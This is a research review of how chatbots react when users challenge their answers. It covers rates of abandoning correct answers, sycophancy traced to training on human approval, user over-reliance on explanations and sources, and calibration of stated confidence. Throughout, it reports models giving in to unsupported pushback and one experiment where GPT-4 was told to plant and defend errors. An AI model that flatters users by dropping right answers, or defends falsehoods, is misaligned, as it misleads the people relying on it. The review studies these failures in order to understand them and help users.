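Models also abandoned right answers at different rates depending on the subject, 21% in elementary mathematics and 81% in moral disputes. A model can redo a sum, but a question open to interpretation leaves more room for a plausible counterargument. Some of the "right" answers may also be debatable. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check the answer key for 827 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, and the model disputed 11% of the listed answers.

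Nikeghbal and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes, so these rates may be too high for current chatbots that work through an argument before replying. They also challenged only right answers, always with an argument for a wrong one, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-5.1 resists bad arguments in particular or arguments in general.

### "Are you sure?"

A bare challenge gives the model no argument to assess. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, ran the first large test of such challenges, which they called the FlipFlop experiment. They tested five follow-ups on ten models of the time, using seven sets of questions. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on average. GPT-4 lost 6.4 points and Claude 2 lost 24.8.

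The wording had a large effect. Models lost 8.1 points on average when asked "Are you sure?" and 22.9 when the prompt was "I don't think so, are you sure?" The second prompt adds the user's disagreement but no reason for it.

Newer models vary even more. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 questions in mathematics and reasoning. They responded to each answer with "Are you sure?" and, separately, with "You are wrong!"

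| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": spoiled | "Are you sure?": repaired | "You are wrong!": spoiled | "You are wrong!": repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 gave up 54% of its right answers when asked whether it was sure, but 23% when told it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 7% when asked whether it was sure and 71% when told it was wrong. A user who had learned from one of these models how to interpret a changed answer would have misread the other.

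An experiment on older models suggests that only a small part of these changes would have happened if the models had simply answered twice. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) challenged Gemini 1.5 Flash nine times in a row on mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell from 41% to as low as 29% when the challenge was "You are wrong". When they repeated the question nine times without a challenge, accuracy changed by less than three percentage points.

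### Saying "wrong" and supplying an answer

A user who writes "That's wrong, it's £80" is both disagreeing and supplying a replacement answer. Tran (2026) tested the two separately in *Not One Belief*. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then tried different follow-ups to the same first answers.

| Follow-up | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired |
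|---|---|---|
| A request to answer again | 5 | 0 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 71 | 12 |
| A wrong answer, with no claim that the model erred | 77 | 1 |
| A challenge with a wrong answer | 30 | 0 |
| The correct answer, with no claim that the model erred | 10 | 57 |
| A challenge with the correct answer | 15 | 65 |

The empty challenge made the model abandon 60% of its right answers while repairing only 15% of its wrong ones. It unsettled the model without pointing it anywhere. Supplying the correct answer repaired most of the errors whether or not the message said that the model was wrong. (Most of the 15 right answers "spoiled" by a correct answer reflect faults in the automatic scoring.)

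Starting a new chat corrected none of the model's 81 wrong answers. Giving the model a sentence retrieved from a reference document corrected 67% if the sentence contained the answer and 5% if it did not. The other small models that Tran tested showed broadly the same pattern. Most of the questions tested memory, which leaves a model little to check its answer against.

When a model can work the answer out, a challenge may prompt it to do so. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with and without a line of disagreement to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its working in 15% of replies when nobody objected. Under most politely worded objections, it did so in 70% to 91% of replies, and the great majority of those ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer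 without showing new calculation. When the user stated the opposite opinion, it was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. Counting changed answers would make both models look unstable, although Sonnet was correcting itself and Haiku was giving in.

Huang and Zhang also compared ten models on 240 short moral stories, measuring only whether the verdict changed. Some objections stated the opposite verdict, and others only disputed the model's. The models' rankings under the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than usual when the user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, but only five points more often after a mild dispute. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. A model's sycophancy score is therefore of little use without a description of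 what the user said to it.

Adding an argument to a wrong answer makes it more persuasive. Ni gave Qwen3.5 27B a note naming a wrong option, on 300 questions that it had answered correctly in seven earlier trials. When the note came just before the model answered, the error rate was 22% with the bare claim and 40% with a false argument attached. When the note came before the question, the rates were about 14% and 67%. The model saw the note before giving any answer, so these figures measure the effect of a misleading prompt more than the effect of a challenge to its answer.

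### Sycophancy and training on human approval

When a model abandons a right answer without good reason, the usual explanation is sycophancy, which researchers often trace to how developers train chatbots. A model that has learned to predict text is not yet a good assistant, so developers train it further using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They have people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one, train a second model to predict those choices, and then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly.

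People can prefer a reply for reasons other than accuracy. A rater who believes the coat costs £80 may prefer a reply that apologises and changes its answer to £80 over one that politely defends £75. Saadat and Nemzer cite research from Anthropic in which both people and the models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a wrong but agreeable answer to a correct one. If this happens often enough, the training rewards the chatbot for agreeing.

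Seeking the user's approval probably doesn't fully explain why models abandon correct answers. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) on questions the models had already answered correctly. The models followed a false claim far more often when it was attributed to an expert or a reference work than when the same claim was presented as the user's own belief. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's more often than the user's.

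Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same influence in both cases. The researchers conclude that models treat whatever appears in the conversation as evidence, and that sycophancy occurs when they give an unsupported assertion too much weight.

This doesn't rule out training as a cause. A model that learned from human ratings to defer to users could keep deferring when no user is present. Laban and colleagues suggest that the habit could also come from the example conversations that models learn from. If people in those examples object mostly when the model has made a mistake, the model can learn that an objection means an error. All of these explanations fit the experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues, in which models gave up right answers although nobody expressed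 disagreement.

### The opposite failure

A developer could remove the problem by training a model never to change its answer, but Laban and colleagues warned in 2023 that such a "stubborn" model would be of little use to someone with a valid correction. It would still get a perfect score on their test, because its accuracy could not fall.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found that milder training can have a similar drawback. They measured how often four small open models gave up a right answer when a user simply insisted on a wrong one, and how often they gave up a wrong answer when shown a note containing real evidence. They then trained the models to keep right answers under pressure. In one fact-checking test, this reduced Llama 3.1 8B's unjustified changes of answer by 33 points, but it also reduced its justified corrections by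 about 50 points.

This trade-off isn't inevitable. When Ma and colleagues trained the same model on examples of both kinds, it improved on both measures in three of four tests. Qwen3 8B, which had resisted pressure best at the start, improved on both in only one test.

Commercial models seem to face a similar trade-off between accepting correct suggestions and resisting incorrect ones. Shapira and colleagues gave models suggestions, half of which were incorrect and half of which were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. When the suggestions came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%, so Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic by that measure. When the suggestions came from an apparently reliable source, Opus 5 still adopted only 27%, which means it rejected many correct ones. Sonnet 5 adopted 98%, including nearly all the incorrect ones.

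A model's earlier answer can also make it less likely to accept a correction. When Ni told Qwen3.5 27B the right option without any argument, it corrected 80% of its previously wrong answers. When the conversation also contained its earlier wrong working, it corrected 23%. Including earlier correct working helped the model keep its right answer when given bad advice. A user who has the correct information may therefore get better results by giving it in a new conversation than by arguing after a long wrong answer.

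### What a changed answer tells the user

Suppose a user challenges every answer and some of them change. How much does a change reveal about the first answer? The following figures are illustrative. Assume that 80% of a model's first answers are right, and that a challenge overturns 23% of the right ones, roughly GPT-5.1's rate, and 60% of the wrong ones. The 60% is a guess, because Nikeghbal and colleagues did not challenge wrong answers. Out of 1,000 answers:

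| | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right (800) | 184 | 616 |
| First answer wrong (200) | 120 | 80 |
| Share of first answers that were right | 61% | 89% |

When a model changes its answer, the first answer is still more likely to be right than wrong. The new answer is right at most 39% of the time, because some of the 120 wrong answers will have changed to different wrong answers. If a user always accepted the revision, accuracy would fall from 80% to 74% or less, which is consistent with the results for revision after self-critique.

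When the model changes its answer, the user still has reason to check, because the chance that the first answer was wrong rises from 20% to 39%. A user who looked up all 304 changed answers would find 120 of the 200 errors and miss the 80 among the answers that the model didn't change.

In general, with *p* for the initial accuracy, *h* for the share of right answers overturned and *w* for the share of wrong answers overturned:

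chance that the first answer was right, given a change = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

If *h* and *w* are equal, they cancel out and leave *p*. For example, if the challenge overturns 23% of both right and wrong answers, 184 right answers and 46 wrong ones change. The original answer was right in 184 of those 230 cases, or 80%, which is the same probability the user started with. Llama 3.1 8B, which abandoned 97% of its right answers, must be close to this case. Even if it abandoned every wrong answer too, the user would learn almost nothing from a change about whether the original answer was right.

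When a model changes its answer, the first answer is more likely wrong than right only if *w*, the rate at which the model changes wrong answers, is more than *p* / (1 − *p*) times *h*, the rate at which it changes right ones. At an initial accuracy (*p*) of 80%, *w* must be more than four times *h*, but in the example it is only 2.6 times *h*. The two rates were closer together in the FlipFlop experiment, where models asked "Are you sure?" changed an average of 25% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones. With 80% initial accuracy and those rates, the first answer would be right 73% of the time when the model changed it and 83% of the time when it didn't.

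Saadat and Nemzer found that the effect of asking "Are you sure?" depended on the model. GPT-5.2 went from a right answer to a wrong one 72 times and from a wrong answer to a right one only six times. Gemini 3 Pro corrected a wrong answer seven times and abandoned a right one twice. A user would therefore have done better to keep GPT-5.2's first answer and accept Gemini's second, although nine cases is a small sample for Gemini.

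### Asking for the strongest case on each side

A challenge gives the case for only one side and usually reveals which answer the user favours. Asking for the strongest case for £75 and the strongest case for £80 avoids both problems. It also doesn't ask the model to change its answer, so the model can keep a correct one while the user compares the two arguments.

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) took questions on which two models disagreed and showed the first model the second model's answer. Either a user raised that answer as an objection in the conversation, or the model saw both answers side by side and had to pick the more accurate one. The eight models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, endorsed the opposing answer more often when it came as a user's objection. About half of the first answers were wrong, so endorsing fewer objections is not always an improvement.

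Reading arguments for both sides doesn't reliably make a model more accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposing claims, one true and one false, about little-known technologies. Before and after reading the debate, other models judged which claim was true. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Most of the judging models gained less accuracy than the human readers did.

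Debate may work better when the models actually disagree. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, debated questions about cause and effect that they had answered differently. The debates corrected wrong answers far more often than they replaced right answers with wrong ones. Carro and colleagues instead assigned one debater to defend a falsehood, which is closer to what happens when a user asks a chatbot for the best case on each side and one side is wrong.

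In all three experiments, separate models or separate copies of the same model argued the opposing sides. A chatbot that writes both cases in a single reply may argue one of them weakly, and the experiments didn't test how often it would then pick the right side.

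## People who questioned ChatGPT, and what reasons and sources did to their trust

The experiments so far mostly tested models rather than the people who question them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues report two studies of users, which they ran in mid-2024. In the first, a few people asked ChatGPT their own follow-up questions. In the second, a much larger group judged prepared answers, which let the researchers separate the effects of reasons and sources.

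### Sixteen people ask again

In June 2024, 16 people with varied experience of chatbots each answered three questions using ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o). One question was general knowledge (has Paris hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo?), one concerned health or law (is it illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado?), and one was a calculation. Participants could send as many messages as they liked and open any links ChatGPT gave them, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves. They thought aloud as they worked and rated their confidence in each final answer from 1 to 7.

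ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants agreed with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they agreed with it in nine of those. It gave no answer in the remaining case. Participants' average confidence was 5.97 when they agreed with a right answer and 6.15 when they agreed with a wrong one.

They then answered the same questions again, this time using follow-up prompts. The researchers offered examples, including "Explain why your answer may be wrong", "I think you are wrong. Try again" and "Provide an explanation with supporting sources". One person ran out of time on one question, which left 47 pairs of answers to compare.

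Participants kept their answers in 44 of the 47 cases. In the other three, they changed from a wrong answer to the right one. ChatGPT had switched to the right answer in two of these cases. In the third, ChatGPT was wrong both times, and the participant reached the right answer after several rounds of questions. At least ten of the 47 original answers were wrong, so most of the errors remained.

People's confidence changed far more often than their answers did. It rose in 19 cases, fell in eight and stayed the same in 20. Since only three answers were corrected, people became more confident in at least 16 answers they had not changed. One reason they gave was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer, which is weak evidence because models often repeat wrong answers too. Another was that it had given them more information, but that isn't evidence unless someone checks it.

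Over both rounds, participants gave the right answer in 11 cases although ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of these they had checked sources. One participant had to work out how many grains of rice would go on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer until they found the mistake by checking the sources. In the other four cases, ChatGPT gave no sources, and people succeeded in other ways, such as asking about the same fact repeatedly. However, people still accepted a wrong answer in four of the 30 cases where they checked sources.

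People rarely asked for sources until the researchers suggested it. ChatGPT supplied them in 17 cases in the first round and 30 in the second.

The study was small, and Kim and colleagues intended it to generate ideas rather than test them. The questions were repeats, so participants had already committed to an answer. No comparison group answered twice without the prompts, so some of the changes in confidence might have happened anyway. Participants also chose their own follow-ups, so the results can't isolate the effect of "Explain why your answer may be wrong."

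### Reasons and sources, tested separately

Kim and colleagues ran the second study in August 2024, recruiting American adults online and analysing responses from 308 of them. They preregistered the study, recording their design and planned analysis before collecting the data. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two options, such as whether more people have been to the surface of the Moon or to the bottom of the Mariana Trench. Each question came with one prepared reply from "Theta", an AI system the researchers had invented.

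Four of Theta's eight replies were right and four were wrong. In each group of four, one reply gave only the answer, one added an explanation, one added three links to sources, and one added both. The researchers had GPT-4o write explanations for both the right and wrong answers, and took the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Participants could open the links but did not find out whether any answer was right. They could also write a follow-up question, but Theta never replied.

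| Theta's reply | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Wanted to follow up on right answers | Wanted to follow up on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 34.4% | 47.1% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 12.7% | 25.6% |

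When answers came without reasons or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had picked hard questions. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had answered each question correctly, so the wrong option usually looked more plausible.

Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6. The increase for wrong answers is about 14 people out of 308 and, taken alone, could be due to chance. The evidence that explanations increase agreement with wrong answers is stronger if we combine the replies with and without sources and leave out self-contradictory explanations. In that analysis, people agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers that had an explanation and 73.2% of those that had none.

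Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When people opened at least one link attached to a wrong answer, they still accepted that answer 63% of the time, but they got the question right more often than when they opened none (37.0% compared with 24.2%). Part of this gap may exist because careful people are more likely to open links.

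Unopened links can also reassure people. Several participants wrote that the presence of sources made Theta's answers more credible, and average confidence after a wrong answer was 5.43 out of 7 with sources and 4.92 without. The links in this experiment were real and mostly led to accurate pages. Invented or irrelevant links could reassure people just as much without helping them catch errors.

Whether sources work better with or without an explanation depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment, where Theta was right half the time, participants answered 52.6% of questions correctly with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. If the same rates of agreement held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would score 69.2% with sources alone and 74.2% with both. Someone who accepted every answer from that AI would score 90%, so participants would get more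 questions wrong by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones. People might behave differently with a more accurate AI or easier questions.

Explanations made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions, which matters for the advice to ask a chatbot for a critique. The share who wanted to ask anything further about a right answer fell from 71.4% to 28.2% when it came with an explanation, and the fall was almost as large for wrong answers. ChatGPT and similar chatbots give explanations by default, so many users may never feel the need to question an answer. Few of the follow-ups that participants did write challenged the answer. In a sample of 200, 61% asked for more about the topic, 28.5% asked for sources or an explanation, and 14.5% expressed doubt or disagreement.

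### Why reasons persuade whether or not they are true

Participants also rated how well each reply justified its answer. On a seven-point scale, replies with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

People found it hard to tell which of the two explanations for the Mariana Trench question was right. Both are correct that 12 astronauts walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972. The explanation for the right answer then puts the number of people who have reached the bottom of the trench at over 20, while the one for the wrong answer puts it at fewer than 20. The same model wrote both in the same confident style and with similar detail, so a reader who doesn't already know the number of divers has almost no way to judge between them.

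In that position, people tend to rely on signs that often accompany knowledge, such as fluency and detail. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people found explanations compelling even when they said little. Some people also see the mere fact that a system explains itself as a reason to trust it. Nine of the 16 people in the first study thought ChatGPT's replies at least partly described how it had reached its answers, but a model's stated reasons often don't. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on AI advice, suggests that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

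*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) later found much the same with a different kind of task. In the experiment, 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also saw its explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong predictions, and made no significant difference to accuracy. This is unsurprising, since people can't confirm that a student passed from an explanation that the student studies for many hours a week.

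*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes scoring a model's justifications by how well they help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. According to the paper, improving that score requires outside information suited to the subject, so better-written reasons are not enough.

In three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers, the details contradicted the answer, so readers could have spotted the error. For example, the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil came with populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People agreed with the answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted it and 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent.

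This comparison is less secure than the others because the contradictions arose by accident in three questions, and people may have found those wrong answers less plausible for other reasons. People still accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation disproved them, only slightly less than the 73.2% for wrong answers with no explanation. The contradictions therefore did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of an explanation.

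### Explanations that make checking cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), some explanations made people less likely to accept an AI's wrong answers. Across five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw an explanation, which was the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, that route passed through a wall.

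The drawn route reduced how often people accepted a wrong exit on the largest mazes, which were 50 squares across, but made no clear difference on small and medium-sized ones. When the researchers gave the route as written directions ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted more wrong exits than with a drawn route, and about as many as with no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the drawn route turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

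Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by proposing that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In a small maze, people can find the exit almost as quickly as they can check a route, so the explanation saves them little effort. In a large one, finding the exit takes a long time but following a line by eye is quick, so checking is more attractive. Written directions take so much effort to trace that many people accept the suggestion without checking. If this account is right, a bigger reward should also encourage checking. People did accept fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

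The same account helps explain what happened with Theta. Participants had to open a link and read a page to check a claim about the Mariana Trench, and the researchers paid everyone $3.75 regardless of how many questions they answered correctly.

The two experiments also differ in whether an explanation proves the answer. A route that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, and the researchers made sure that every wrong route had a visible fault. A chatbot's explanation can be short, clear and consistent but still false. The drawn route is more like the working for the coat sum, which a reader can check step by step. When the answer depends on a fact the reader doesn't know, a source is more useful, if the reader opens it.

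### What people did when they caught errors

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how people who catch errors work differently from people who miss them. They recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used GPT-4 to rank items by their usefulness for survival on the Moon or in a desert, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the model to include specific errors, such as false admission prices, and to defend them if anyone objected. They measured overreliance by how far these errors affected the work participants handed in.

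People who let fewer errors through tended to read the task before using the chatbot, and several said they had a rough plan of their own first. In the ranking task, they typically read the chatbot's reply and then ranked the items themselves. One participant asked what conditions were like on the Moon and used the answer to work out which items would be useful. People who let more errors through often went back to the chatbot for each item, switching pages three or four times in ten seconds.

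In the trip-planning task, people with high overreliance pasted text, often whole paragraphs, five or six times a minute and left it unedited. Those with low overreliance pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text. This difference is partly a result of how overreliance was measured, because anyone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes the errors in it.

In the ranking task, nine people paused, apparently in doubt, and then typed follow-up questions. They asked things like "But there is no air on the moon?", which was a good objection to the model's claim that matches would be vital there. Yet this pattern appeared only among people with high overreliance. One participant reported discussing a disagreement with the model and concluded, "it convinced me".

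Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which experiments often treat as the same thing. These nine people doubted the answer, but they raised their doubts with the system that had made the error, even though they had a search engine on the same screen.

The experiment was harsher than normal use in one respect, because the model was instructed never to back down. A real chatbot might have conceded the point about the matches, but it might also have abandoned a right answer under the same questioning. The behaviour patterns are also only correlations. Participants had 15 minutes for each task, and someone short of time may both paste more and miss more errors. Reading the instructions carefully might not have helped that person catch more of them.

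A model that defends its errors can mislead people who are trying to think for themselves. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss questions about science, logic and probability with GPT-4.5. In the last conversation of the first experiment, the model always argued against the student's original answer, which was wrong about half the time. The 123 students adopted the model's answer in 79% of cases, and no more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The students had been very unsure of their original answers, so they were probably easier to persuade than most users would be on a subject they knew.

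Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that the people who best resisted persuasion had a high "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues found no clear sign that this trait affected how much a drawn route helped people in the largest mazes.

Learning the correct answers made a larger difference. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation came to trust an accurate model more than an inaccurate one. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong every time persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had been right every time. Users of real chatbots often lack such feedback. Someone who asks for advice on a diet or a career may wait months to learn whether it was good, and may never know how much of the result was due to the advice.

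## Asking a model how sure it is

A user who can't check an answer can still ask the model how likely it is to be right, or which parts of it are doubtful. The model can respond without changing its answer, so this avoids the risk of replacing a right answer with a wrong one. The response helps the user only if the model expresses more doubt about its wrong answers than about its right ones.

### Testing stated confidence

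Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions and attaches a percentage to each answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

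ECE = (5/10 × 0.10) + (5/10 × 0.20) = 0.15

A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0. Real tests need far more than ten answers, because in this example one more right answer would change a group's accuracy by 20 points. ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. This chatbot is overconfident by 15 points, because its average confidence is 75% and its accuracy is 60%.

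A chatbot that gave 60% for all ten answers would have an ECE of zero, since six of the ten are right, but its percentages wouldn't help anyone find the four wrong ones. Researchers also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The chatbot that always gives 60% scores 0.5, the same as guessing, while the chatbot in the table scores 0.71.

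### The percentages models give

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time.

The gap between confidence and accuracy depended on the difficulty of the question. In one task, the models guessed the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and current age, and stated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. The researchers calculated the true chance from American life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The models were thus overconfident on hard questions, where a user most needs a warning, and underconfident on easy ones. People show the same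 pattern.

On this task, the five reasoning models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six. Developers have since released newer models, but researchers are still working on overconfidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) proposes extra training to reduce it.

Whether a model states its confidence in words or as a number can matter too. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words and in 80% when it gave a number. This suggests asking for words rather than a number, although the figures may not hold for other models.

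Stated confidence can also change for reasons unrelated to the answer. Tran found that Qwen2.5 7B's stated confidence fell as the user sent more messages, even when its accuracy stayed the same or rose. A user who asks this model how sure it is after a long argument may get a low figure because the conversation was long.

### What readers infer from an explanation

Most users never ask for a percentage and judge an answer by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared those judgements with the model's internal confidence, which chatbots don't normally display. When a model chooses between options A to D, it calculates a probability for each letter. If C has the highest probability, at 46%, the model answers C with an internal confidence of 46%. For questions without options, the researchers asked the model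 whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true" as its internal confidence.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini on trivia. Each of 301 participants read 40 questions with the model's answers and, in most cases, its explanations, then estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers chose questions with a wide range of internal confidence, so the models were right 50% to 63% of the time.

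| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, readers of matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC, model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC, readers of matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

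With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence was a much better guide to which answers were right, but the explanations did not convey it. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by trusting the models too much.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", at three lengths. Readers trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text did not help readers spot errors. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

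The wording strongly affected readers' confidence, so Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "sure" above 75%. The table shows that readers' calibration and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones both improved.

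This was a simulation, since no participant saw matched wording throughout. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which makes the result look better than it would with new readers. For GPT-3.5, the average improvement across all the cut-offs they tried was a little over half as large.

Matched wording helped people tell when the model was likely to be wrong, but it did not help them answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, because they didn't know enough to find the right answer. Across these experiments, when people rejected the model's answer, their own choice was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. Matched wording would be more useful to people who could look up the answer.

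Telling a model to express doubt can also introduce an error. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and it correctly chose velocity. When they told it to explain briefly why it was not sure, it ended by stating that a different option was correct. A user who asks a model to express doubt about a correct answer could be misled in the same way.

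### Asking why the answer may be wrong

In 1980, the psychologists Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested a similar request on people. They had participants answer general-knowledge questions, give reasons and state their confidence. Writing a reason against their chosen answer made participants better calibrated, but writing only a reason in favour did not. Later researchers called this approach "consider the opposite". Michael and colleagues suggest that prompting models to criticise themselves might improve their calibration too.

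Reasons in favour of an answer don't seem to help models judge how sure to be either. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that models became more confident in their answers when they reasoned first, especially if the answers were wrong.

Asking models for reasons against an answer has had mixed results. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had reasoning models answer questions and state their confidence. They then gave the reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked how confident it was in the original answer. Asking the copy neutrally to reconsider slightly worsened calibration on average, while asking it to find flaws improved calibration, most of all on hard factual questions.

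The models in this average changed in different ways. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 became better calibrated, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident. Claude had been the best calibrated model before the review, but afterward it gave a confidence of 90% to 95% nearly twice as often. Users can't assume that a model will give a more cautious or more accurate confidence figure after searching for flaws.

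In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models to look for ambiguities and gaps in their own reasoning, then revise both the answer and the confidence. Over several rounds, calibration improved slightly on mathematics but worsened on factual questions. Qwen2.5 7B's expected calibration error (ECE) on one factual test rose from 0.195 to 0.238 after self-critique. Repeated critique made the Qwen model more confident and the Llama model less confident on all three sets of questions the researchers examined.

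Considering rival answers separately has worked better. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, point out that a model that knows little about an actor may give 60% confidence to a birth year of 1980 and also, when asked separately, to 1990. Both can't be right. Their method adds up the confidence in the rival answers and divides each figure by the total if it exceeds 100%:

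adjusted confidence in 1980 = 60 / (60 + 60) = 50%

If the model also gave 60% to 1985, the adjusted figure would fall to 33%. The full method also measures how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. On two sets of short factual questions, its ECE was an average of 0.077 and 0.092 lower than the best alternative's.

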